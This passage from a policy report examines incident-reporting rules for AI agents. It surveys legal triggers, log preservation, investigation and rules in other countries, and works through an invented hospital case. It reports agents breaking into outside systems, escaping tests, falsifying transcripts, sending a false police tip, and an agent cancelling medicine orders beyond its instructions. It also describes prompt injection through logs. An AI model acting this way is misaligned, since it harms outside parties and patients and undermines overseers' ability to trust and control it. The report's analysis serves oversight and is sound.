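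A formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, because both companies' agents were in tests. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption may also apply differently to different models. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exemption would be a weaker defence for that model if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market.

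An exemption for testing makes sense for failures that stay in the laboratory, but little sense once an agent has reached somebody else's servers. A legislature could add one sentence to the law that ends the exemption, for reporting purposes, whenever a model under test affects a person or system outside the company.

### Harm, behaviour and near misses

The next table applies three tests to the 2026 incidents. California and the Commission have taken a position on very few of these incidents, so most of the answers are interpretations of the legal texts.

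| Incident | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | A rule covering any unauthorised access to an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | OpenAI reported it, but commentators disagree on whether it had to | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents try to steal API keys through RubyGems | Very unlikely | Unclear; OpenAI did not report it | Only if attempts count |
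| OpenAI's agent breaks into Australia's Medicare portal | Very unlikely | Doubtful, since OpenAI found no sign of access to personal data | Yes |
| Anthropic's models break into real systems during tests | Very unlikely | Unclear; the Commission is assessing Anthropic's replies | Yes |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No, because it used a public form |
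| Anthropic's models file US visa applications | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No, because it used a public website |

The event that triggered the duty to report had more effect on these cases than the length of the deadline. If the Medicare breach had been reportable from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented it, a first notice would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour rule, 17 August under the Code's five days, 19 August under Moran's bill and 27 August under California's 15 days. Even the last of these dates was two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency.

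Harm-based triggers have advantages. Deaths and billion-dollar losses are hard to dispute, few companies would object to reporting them, and an authority could read every report. But a break-in that hurts nobody can reveal the same fault as a harmful one, so an authority that waits for harm will learn of it late. Harm can also be slow to appear or hard to trace. If agents stole a password in May and a criminal used it in November, the developer might never connect the two.

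Behaviour-based triggers depend on what the agent did. A trigger for unauthorised access covers most of the serious incidents of 2026, and the developer can often apply it from its own logs without knowing what the victim lost. It would miss an agent that does great damage while staying within its permissions. For example, if an agent running a company's payroll misread a tax table and underpaid 10,000 workers, only a harm-based trigger would cover the mistake, because the agent was authorised to use the payroll system.

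Tying the trigger to limits set by the operator, as the US agencies' definition of a control incident does, has another weakness, because a company that gives its agents few limits will have few violations to report. The test should therefore depend on whether the system's owner gave the agent the right to enter it. Deception is also hard to capture through reporting, because a developer cannot report one that fooled it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of a policy memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, warn that models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful results) have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that scientists lack reliable methods for reducing the problem.

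Near-miss triggers can give the earliest warning, as the Hugging Face case shows. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal package store. As far as the company knew, no outsider had been harmed yet. If OpenAI had been required to report the event within 72 hours, the notice would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. An authority would have had to read it and act very quickly to prevent any harm, but a trigger based on harm or outside access could not have required a notice until the attack was under way.

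Near misses are hard to define because every blocked command could foreseeably have become an incident, and an agent that writes software may run into permission checks all day. A mandate could therefore require reports of near misses only when an agent got past a safeguard.

Moran's bill also covers dangerous capabilities, which a developer could discover before any incident. Reports of these would help a government prepare for what models can do, but not for an agent of modest ability that is placed where it can cause harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's model types, sent the false murder tip by filling in a web form, which requires no dangerous capability.

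### A combined trigger

No single test catches everything, so a mandate for agents needs several. It could require a report when an agent:

- gains access to an outside system or account without its owner's permission, or takes control of an internal system that its operator had closed to it;
- gets out of the environment meant to contain it, or disables or falsifies monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this;
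- deceives a public authority, or makes a legal or financial commitment to an outsider that nobody authorised;
- contributes to a death, a serious injury, a major financial loss or a serious breach of someone's rights.

The rule about outside access would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's break-ins. The rule about authorities would have covered the police tip and the visa applications. The attempted theft through RubyGems would remain borderline, because nobody knows whether the agents got any keys. A duty to report on reasonable belief would help there, since the developer would have to file before establishing the facts.

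These rules apply no matter who directed the agent, so they cover agents hijacked through prompt injection and agents that criminals use on purpose. Criminal use would add the most reports. Anthropic banned an average of roughly 16 accounts a week for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, though many of those users may not have broken into anything. An authority could accept a regular summary of such cases and require individual reports only for confirmed break-ins.

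The authority could probably manage the number of other reports, at least at 2026 levels. By Anthropic's count, its records contained only four serious break-ins and some milder cases, and a rule that covers actual access would leave out nearly all the other transcripts that its search flagged. How much the authority has to sort depends on the rule's wording, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the sorting of incident information one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

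Numerical thresholds would be useful for financial loss, where companies need to know what "major" means. They are less useful for unauthorized access. A rule that exempted break-ins affecting fewer than 100 people would exempt an agent's break-in to one hospital administrator's account, even though that account might give access to thousands of patient records.

### Deployers and open models

Who must report matters as much as what they report. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train frontier models. If a travel firm's booking agent buys hundreds of trips that nobody ordered, none of these laws requires the firm to report it, however large the loss. The model's developer may not know about the purchases, because the orders and complaints are in the firm's records.

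The EU goes somewhat further. Once its high-risk rules begin to apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious incident immediately to the supplier, and then to the authorities. That would cover a bank whose agent decides on loans but probably not the travel firm. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, as well as tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Illinois must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and their reports must explain why the event qualifies (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The maintainers of RubyGems could hardly have explained that in May, when they did not know the attack involved AI.

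Matias and Zhang criticise laws that cover models according to the computing power used to train them. New York defines frontier models by the resources that went into training them, but an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can do and where people use it. A model that was cheap to train but has access to a company's bank account can do more harm than an expensive one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would replace the threshold with criteria based on autonomy, tool use and the setting in which the agent works. These criteria would fit agents better but be harder to administer, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it used, whereas the same model may have no tools in one company and control of the payment system in another.

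It might be simplest to keep the computing threshold for developers and add a separate test for deployers. The test could require a deployer to report any event in the combined trigger if its agent can, without a person's approval, move money, change other people's records or run code outside a closed environment. A firm whose agent only drafts emails for staff to send would not have to report. The test would still cover many small firms, which is a reason to keep the list of events short.

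Open models are a harder problem because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Article 55 applies to open models with systemic risk as well as closed ones, but a developer can't report an incident if it never sees the records. For this reason, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain.

They support this with evidence that powerful agents are already widespread. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and about half of the downloaded agents could operate in unrestricted settings. This evidence doesn't show how often agents caused harm. But if the law required only developers to report, nobody would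 have both the duty to report harm from an open model and the records needed to notice it.

Whoever holds the logs should therefore be responsible for reporting. For a closed model that a developer serves from its own computers, that means both the developer and the deployer, who could file jointly. For an open model, the deployer may be solely responsible, or may share responsibility with the cloud company that rents out the machines. The model's developer would still need to be told about faults in the model, because other firms will be running copies with the same fault, and no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

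A reporting duty on deployers will reach legitimate businesses that use open models, but not a criminal who runs one at home. Information about criminals' attacks will have to come from victims, security firms and the platforms the agents pass through, which is a good reason to let people report an incident without first proving that an AI agent caused it.

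## Filing, preserving evidence and investigating

People who notice something has gone wrong often can't tell at first whether an agent caused it, let alone why. The response therefore has to start before anyone knows the cause. Someone has to stop the harm, save the records and tell the authority what they know so far. Investigators can then work out what happened, and the companies involved can fix the fault and warn others who may have the same fault.

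### A hospital case

In an invented case, a Kenyan software firm has built an agent on a US developer's model. A Brazilian hospital group runs the agent on servers rented from a cloud company in Ireland, and the agent sends requests to the model on the US developer's servers. Each evening, the agent goes through the medicine orders at a hospital in São Paulo and flags duplicates for a pharmacist to check.

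At 20:10 one Monday, the agent cancels 40 orders, although nobody told it to cancel any. During the night, a patient who missed a dose of an epilepsy drug has a seizure, and another who missed insulin needs intensive care. At 07:30 on Tuesday, a nurse asks the pharmacy why a dose has not arrived.

This case fits the US agencies' definition of a control incident because the agent went well beyond its task without being told to by its operator or an attacker. An agent can cause a control incident just by handling a routine job badly, although *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the word "rogue". If the pharmacy system had refused the cancellations, the event would probably have been a near miss.

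### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance containing ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) specifically mentions unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to deployers, such as the hospital group.

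Most preparation consists of limiting what an agent can do. It should have access only to the information and tools its task requires, and its instructions should state its limits. The operator should be able to cut it off quickly, and should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. Staff should also agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, and rehearse their response. The hospital ignored the simplest of these precautions by giving an agent that only had to flag orders permission to cancel them.

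For the detection stage, the agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work and are secure. For the response stage, they recommend collecting and analysing evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. Before restarting an agent, the operator should verify and strengthen its containment. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after it resumed testing, which shows why this matters. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

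The guidance leaves severity scores to future work, so two companies could still rate the same incident very differently.

### Tracing the event to an agent

In the hospital case, a pharmacist opens the pharmacy system's change history and finds that one account cancelled all 40 orders within two minutes. The account belongs to the agent, so staff suspend it and restore the orders. If the agent had used a pharmacist's login, the history would have pointed to that pharmacist.

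*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 23 experts on what to record about security incidents involving agents. It recommends recording whether an agent acted with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity. It also recommends recording the full chain of delegation, because an agent may receive its task from another agent. Without that chain, an investigator could blame the agent that carried out an action when the fault lay in its instructions.

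The records also need to make sense to a person. An agent that operates a website may leave a log of clicks at particular points on the screen, but the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this difference the "semantic gap" and consider it an open research problem for agents.

Uber already traces more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Its tool reconstructs an agent's activity from the prompt through the model's reasoning and tool calls to the outcome. NVIDIA does not give an error rate, but Uber's use of the tool at this scale suggests that the volume of data is not a good reason to go without such records.

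Uber can identify its own agents, however, while an outside victim such as RubyGems may have nothing to go on.

### Preserving the records

Hospital staff need to stop the agent at once, but stopping it the wrong way can destroy evidence. At each step, a model works from its context, which is all the text available to it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context may disappear once an incident is over. The hospital should therefore pause the Irish server and copy its contents before anyone restarts or reinstalls the agent.

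No single company has everything an investigator would need.

| Who | Records | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, Brazil | The agent's task and permissions, the pharmacy system's change history, patient records | Which orders the agent cancelled and who came to harm |
| Software firm, Kenya | The agent's code and standing instructions, and a history of changes to both | Whether a recent change affected the agent's behaviour |
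| Cloud company, Ireland | The agent's working memory and activity logs, stored for the hospital, and records of who logged in to the servers | What passed between the pharmacy system and the model, and whether an intruder interfered |
| Model developer, United States | The requests its model received, the model's reasoning and answers, the exact model version | What information the model had and what it wrote before the agent cancelled the orders |

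Some of these records may not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A hospital group might well want such an agreement to protect its patients, but the model's reasoning would then survive only if the agent's own software had saved it.

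Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires it. They also recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts. By this standard, logs from an agent that can change medicine orders would also be kept longer.

The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it does not explicitly require the logs to cover tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. It would have been too short for one of Anthropic's incidents, which happened in January 2026 and came to light that August.

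A fixed retention period will always be too short for some incidents, so a regime also needs a way to stop deletion. As soon as the hospital suspects the agent, it should be able to send the other three companies a preservation notice requiring them to keep everything relevant until the authority releases them. GovAI's recommendation that rules specify which data developers must preserve would also help, because a notice can't recover records that a company never made.

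Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the logs. One common safeguard is to give each record a fingerprint, a short code that the software calculates from the record and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its fingerprint, and H is a function for which nobody can practically find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes record 12, its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it change. An outside party that has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change.

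A chain of fingerprints protects a record only from the moment the software writes it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had made some transcripts show a different command from the one they ran, and the chain would preserve such a false entry. Investigators should therefore compare the agent's logs with records it can't write to, such as the pharmacy system's change history.

Log entries can be hard to put in order even when nobody has tampered with them. The agent cancelled the orders at 20:10 on Monday in São Paulo, which was 02:10 on Tuesday in Nairobi. The clocks on different servers may also differ by seconds or minutes. The companies should give all times in one time zone and state how accurate their clocks are.

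### The first notice

The first notice should contain what the reporter knows and leave the rest blank, as staged reports in finance do. There is no standard form for AI incidents. CSET (2025), a follow-up to Dixon and Frase's paper, found no policy framework for reporting them systematically. For agents, Ezell and colleagues would include the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent could use and what each tool allowed it to do. These details are easy to find early, and they let an authority see that two reports concern the same product.

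The hospital could send this notice at 15:00 on Tuesday:

| Field | First notice |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The hospital group, with the name and telephone number of a manager on duty |
| Event | An agent cancelled 40 medicine orders on Monday between 20:10 and 20:12, São Paulo time (23:10 to 23:12 UTC). Its task was only to flag duplicates |
| Discovery | A nurse noticed a missing dose at 07:30 on Tuesday |
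| Harm so far | One patient had a seizure and another is in intensive care. Doctors are checking everyone else affected |
| System | Name and version of the agent, the Kenyan firm that built it, and the US developer's model. Exact model version not yet confirmed |
| Tools | The pharmacy system, with permission to read, flag and cancel orders |
| Current state | Agent suspended, orders restored |
| Evidence | Server contents and pharmacy history copied; preservation notices sent to the other three companies |
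| Cause | Unknown. The hospital has not ruled out an attack |
| Others at risk | Eleven other hospitals use the agent. The Kenyan firm has told them to suspend it |
| Next update | Friday |

The notice leaves out patients' names and the logs themselves, which the authority does not need on the first day. The entry on other hospitals is the most urgent, because the agent runs every evening.

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition with more than 120 members, proposed a slower timetable in a draft standard called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would file a first report within four business days,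 a preliminary factual report within 30 days and an update on their fixes within 90 days. They would also have to preserve detailed records. Cybersecurity Dive reports a separate 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

If these periods ran from Tuesday morning, the Kenyan firm could wait until Friday to warn the other hospitals, and by then they would have run the agent on three more evenings. The first report would be due the following Monday. Those limits may suit a complicated break-in that is already over, but a fault that could hurt someone the same night requires an immediate warning.

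SAFE handles intent better, because an incident would be reportable whether or not a person or an agent meant to cause it. A company could therefore apply the test on the first day, before it knows why its agent acted that way.

By Friday, the hospital has learned from its logs that the agent also cancelled two orders the previous Friday. A pharmacist had assumed it was a software glitch and restored the orders before the patients missed a dose. The hospital adds this to its update, along with the exact model version.

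### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues match each of their three types of cause to the records most likely to reveal it.

| Type of cause | What it includes | Most useful records | Question for the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | System documentation, change histories, scaffolding logs | Did a recent change to the model or the agent's software matter? |
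| Contextual factors | The demands of the task, the tools, the information available | The user's instructions, outside text the agent read, details of the tools | Did the agent have too much access? Did any order contain hidden instructions? |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's reasoning, answers and actions | Did the agent misread the orders, or did it choose the wrong action? |

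The term "cognitive errors" describes mistakes that investigators can observe in an agent's output and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Change histories are especially useful because a developer may not know which of its changes caused a problem. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

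In the hospital case, the cause emerges gradually from the records. Staff renew long-running orders on Mondays, which leaves an expired order beside each new, active one. On the Thursday before the incident, the Kenyan firm updated the agent's software to shorten the pharmacy system's replies. This saved money but cut off the column that showed which orders had expired, so the model received 40 pairs of orders that looked identical. In its written reasoning, the model considered flagging the pairs, then decided that cancelling the newer order in each would finish the job sooner.

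A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, so investigators should test this explanation by running the task again. They need the same model version, settings and inputs, and a copy of the pharmacy system in which the agent can't hurt anyone. If the agent cancels orders in 14 of 20 runs with the updated software and in none of 20 with the old version, that is strong evidence that the update contributed.

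Seeing no cancelled orders in 20 runs of the old version doesn't prove that it was safe. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and a version that cancelled orders 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of cancelling none in 20 runs. Taking away the agent's permission to cancel orders is a better fix than just reversing the update, because it works even if the investigators have misunderstood the cause.

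Outsiders rarely have enough information for an analysis like this. After researchers found the flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft fixed it and public advisories described what had happened. Ezell and colleagues point out that the advisories did not explain exactly why the agent had complied with the email. To judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

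### The final report

Eight weeks after the incident, the hospital group, the Kenyan firm and the US developer could file a joint final report:

| Field | Final report |
|---|---|
| Events | A software update on Thursday; two cancelled orders on Friday, which a pharmacist restored; 40 cancelled orders on Monday |
| Harm | Two patients seriously harmed, both since recovered. Doctors found no lasting harm to the others |
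| System factor | The update removed the status of each order from the information that reached the model |
| Contextual factor | The hospital had given the agent permission to cancel orders, which its task did not require |
| Cognitive error | The agent cancelled orders when its instructions were to flag them |
| Explanations ruled out | Hidden instructions in the orders, an intruder on the servers, a change of model version |
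| Remaining doubt | Why the model exceeded its instructions in some runs and not in others |
| Fixes | The hospital has removed the permission. The Kenyan firm has restored the missing column and now tests each update on sample orders. The developer is studying why the model exceeded its instructions |
| Evidence | Full logs available to investigators on request |
| Lesson for others | Check which information an update removes, and do not give an agent permissions its task does not need |

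A report that gave only "the AI made a mistake" as the cause would have left out two of the three faults, both of which were easier to fix than the model. The entry on remaining doubt is also important, because a company under pressure to close a case may present its best guess as an established cause.

### Sensitive details

The full logs of this incident would contain patients' diagnoses, the Kenyan firm's code and perhaps details of how the US developer's model works. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the report and have companies keep the complete ones for investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the evidence a company records from the evidence it discloses.

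This distinction matters for one item on their list, records of the authentication tokens (digital keys) that an agent used to get into other systems. These records help to show whose authority the agent was using, but a report that contained a working token could let a reader into the pharmacy system. The report should identify the token without reproducing it, and the hospital should cancel the token anyway.

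Attackers could also exploit the reporting system. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into a company that has a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal the company's secrets. Publishing only totals gives partial protection. If an authority publishes a category of incident once it has received five reports, a competitor could file four false ones and wait to see whether the category appears. If it does, the competitor knows that someone has filed a real report. An authority can make this harder by verifying who is reporting and counting only incidents it has confirmed.

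An attacker can hide instructions in a log, and an AI agent that summarises the log for a report may follow them and disclose something it should have left out. The same can happen with agents that sort reports for an authority, so the authority should give them no access to its other files.

For published reports, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories instead of narrative text, because a category that contains many incidents doesn't identify anyone. But broad categories can hide the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same type of self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A simple classification would record both as collisions with similar injuries. The authority would do better to keep the full narrative, publish the categories, and issue a separate anonymous account when a case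 has a lesson others need. In the hospital case, that account could describe the missing column without naming the country, the drugs or the patients' conditions.

### Who should investigate

The companies have the expertise and the records, but each has a reason to favour one explanation. The hospital would rather blame the update, the Kenyan firm would rather blame the permission, and both could blame the model. Each explanation is partly true, so any of the three could write an accurate report that left out its own contribution.

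According to GovAI, the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, checking that they do, and making sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. Its other five recommendations cover near misses, incidents during training and internal use, tracing agents, preserving data and safe harbours.

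These recommendations depend on one another. An independent investigator can do little if the developer has deleted its logs, and better logs will not lead to an investigation if nobody has to report the incident.

A rule requiring independent investigations needs a threshold. A reasonable one would cover cases where an agent contributes to a death or serious injury, breaks into an outside organisation's systems, or falsifies the records people use to monitor it. The hospital case would qualify because of the injuries. Among near misses, the takeover of an internal package store by OpenAI's agents, discovered on 5 July 2026, would be a good candidate.

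The investigator needs legal power to obtain records from every company involved. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only within the scope OpenAI allowed. In the hospital case, an invitation from the US developer would not give an investigator access to the Kenyan firm's files. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse such incidents. An authority could hire outside evaluators to help, provided it pays them itself and decides what they may publish.

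They also point out that confidential investigations can leave the public unable to judge whether they were done properly. They suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends. An authority could also publish how many investigations it has opened and closed, and how many of its recommended fixes are outstanding.

### Evaluators inside the developer

An outside organisation can also place its staff inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and employees. METR's investigation at Anthropic, which had an initial period of eight weeks and included access to confidential information, comes close to this. The US agencies recommend that organisations prepare by working with independent auditors and evaluators before an incident occurs.

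Embedded evaluators have a big advantage over investigators who arrive later, because they already know which records exist. METR's researchers had to return to OpenAI after noticing that their data were incomplete. Embedded evaluators can also see how a company makes decisions. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that stopping the test was unnecessary, an embedded evaluator could have questioned that advice, or at least recorded the reasons for it.

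But an evaluator can't stop a test or demand a document unless its agreement with the developer allows it, and the developer may be able to end the agreement or redact the findings. Evaluators who spend months with a team may also become reluctant to criticise it. If they reviewed the safeguards that later failed, they would be investigating their own work if they led the investigation, so they should give evidence to an independent one instead.

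Embedded evaluators also see only one company's part of an incident. In the hospital case, an evaluator at the US developer could discover that the list of orders had no status column when it reached the model, but could not tell whether the pharmacy system had never sent the column or the Kenyan firm's software had removed it. Most incidents at deployers will have this problem, so embedded evaluators will probably be more useful for incidents during a developer's own training and testing.

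An authority could make better use of evaluators by protecting their right to contact it. An evaluator who saw agents escape from a test could then tell the authority at once, even if the developer wanted to finish its own inquiry first.

### Fixing the fault and sharing the lesson

A company's promise to fix a fault is easily forgotten, so the authority should set a date for each fix and ask for evidence that it works. In the hospital case, investigators could repeat the 20 runs with the corrected software and confirm separately that the pharmacy system now blocks the agent from cancelling any order.

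The fix also has to reach companies that were not part of the incident. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to reuse, and that no single company or part of the industry should control its findings. The draft covers near misses and promises confidentiality, with NASA's reporting system for pilots as a model. But SAFE is voluntary, so companies could choose not to report.

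A reusable test is often more helpful than a written warning. NVIDIA mentions a Microsoft tool called RAMPART, which turns real incidents into tests that run whenever a company changes its software. A simple test based on the hospital incident would give the agent pairs of orders with the status column missing, tell it to flag duplicates, and fail it if it cancels anything. The Kenyan firm could run the test before each update and the US developer before each new model, and neither would need to see patient records.

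## What other countries require and can handle

The invented hospital incident hurt patients in Brazil, and one of its causes was a fault in Kenyan software. Brazil's data protection rules might cover it because the agent altered patients' records. If they did, the hospital would have three working days to notify the data protection authority. But the authority would receive a report about damaged records rather than about an agent that exceeded its instructions, so it would have no particular reason to ask which other hospitals used the same agent.

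Outside the EU and the United States, few laws require anyone to report an AI incident as such, so most governments depend on rules for data breaches or cyberattacks.

### Rules and proposals

The table gives the main rules in eleven countries. Some of these countries also have rules for particular industries, such as banking. "AI" marks a rule written for AI. "Cyber only" and "data only" mean that an agent incident is reportable only if it is also a cyber incident or a personal data breach, respectively.

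| Country | Kind of rule | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI | Significant harm, or a risk of it, to life, health, rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment; disruption of information systems critical to national security | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days | State authority, through a national portal | Binding since 2026 |
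| China | AI, for content | Illegal content that a generative AI provider discovers | No fixed period | Relevant departments | Binding since 2023 |
| China | Cyber only | Incidents in the top three of four severity levels | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Industry regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Binding since November 2025 |
| South Korea | AI | Developers of the largest models must report on how they manage risks and safety incidents | None in the act for a particular incident | Ministry of Science and ICT | Binding since January 2026 |
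| Japan | Data only | Leaks that involve sensitive data, financial risk, a deliberate attack or more than 1,000 people | About three to five days, then a fuller report | Personal Information Protection Commission | Binding |
| India | Cyber only | Listed cyber incidents, including unauthorised access | Six hours | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | Binding since 2022 |
| Brazil | Data only | Breaches that could cause significant risk or damage | Three working days | Data protection authority | Binding |
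| Brazil | AI | Serious incidents, including risks to life and serious breaches of fundamental rights | A "reasonable" period for the regulator to define | The competent authority | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 |
| Kenya | Data only | Unauthorised access that creates a real risk of harm | 72 hours | Data Commissioner | Binding |
| Nigeria | Data only | Breaches likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Data Protection Commission | Binding |
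| South Africa | Data only | Unauthorised access to personal information | As soon as reasonably possible | Information Regulator | Binding |
| United Kingdom | Data only | Breaches likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Data protection regulator | Binding |
| Australia | Data only | Breaches likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Information Commissioner | Binding; AI reporting proposed |

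None of the data rules would clearly have covered the Medicare breach, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent saw personal information. India's cyber rule comes closer, since it covers unauthorised access whether or not anyone's data leaked. But it is aimed mainly at the organisation whose systems suffer the incident, and its deadline runs from when that organisation notices or hears of it. Services Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI's email, so even a six-hour deadline would have started almost three months late.

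### Vietnam's broad duty

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. In the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), serious incidents include events that only risk causing significant harm. The harm can be to cybersecurity, so an agent that broke into a government portal and took nothing of value could qualify, as could some near misses. The EU's definition requires that harm has already happened.

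The law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. It also requires deployers and users to record the incident and report it promptly. A "user" is any organisation or individual who interacts directly with an AI system, so the law, read literally, would require a customer to report a booking agent that emptied their bank account. The customer may well be the first to notice, but few customers will know about the duty, and the state seems unlikely to enforce it against them.

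Vietnam's Decree 142, in force since 1 May, sets exact deadlines. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, they apply to providers and deployers, who must also preserve logs and send a follow-up report within 15 days. Earlier drafts had set tighter deadlines, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The decree does not replace other reporting duties, so a bank whose agent leaked customers' details might have to report the same event under the AI, cybersecurity and data protection rules.

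The decree covers foreign companies too, as Morrison Foerster point out, but the law applies to them only if they take part in AI activities "in Viet Nam". Suppose an American developer sells a chatbot in Vietnam, and a separate agent that it never sold there escapes from a test in California and breaks into a Vietnamese ministry's website. The developer could argue that the test was not an AI activity in Vietnam, and the translated text does not settle the point.

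Providers of high-risk systems must give the authorities logs when an inspection requires them, but they do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or a model's parameters. In the hospital case, the logs would probably show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but investigators might need more than the logs to explain why.

IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become a model for other countries. The law's overall structure follows the EU's in sorting AI systems by risk, but its incident rules differ in important ways, particularly in covering risks and placing duties on users.

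### China, South Korea and Japan

China's AI rules require reporting, but mainly of content. According to Convergence Analysis, the 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, retrain the model if necessary and report to the relevant departments. An agent that deleted a company's files would not trigger this duty.

A break-in by an AI agent might trigger China's cyber rules, which apply whether or not AI was involved. A draft from December 2023 required every operator to report an incident in the top three of four severity levels within one hour. Those levels included incidents that caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $694,000) or stopped a main function of critical infrastructure for more than two hours. The final measures kept the one-hour limit for critical infrastructure but gave most other operators four hours.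 Like the EU's thresholds for financial firms, these thresholds suit large outages better than a quiet break-in by an agent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its main safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. The ministry therefore learns how a developer has prepared, but the act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines after the act took effect in January 2026.

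Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. It lets the government investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance, so it depends on companies being willing to cooperate. A developer with a reputation to protect in Japan may well do so, but the government must first learn of the incident.

### India's cyber rule and planned database

CERT-In's directions of April 2022 set one of the shortest reporting deadlines in the table. The incidents they list include unauthorised access and attacks on AI systems, and an organisation can add details after its first report. It must also keep its logs for 180 days and synchronise its clocks with a common source, which would help anyone reconstruct what an agent did.

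The directions do not cover harm that an AI system does while working as its operator allowed. For example, a lender's agent might reject loan applicants because their names suggest a particular caste. The lender would not have to report this to CERT-In, because nobody has broken into a system and no data has leaked.

India plans to fill part of this gap with a national AI incident database, which MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) proposed. The guidelines list "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles. The consultancy EY's *AI governance guidelines* says the database would improve safety without adding compliance burdens, and AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes the wider approach as a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and technical tools. If reporting is voluntary, a company could hide the biased loan agent by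 not reporting it.

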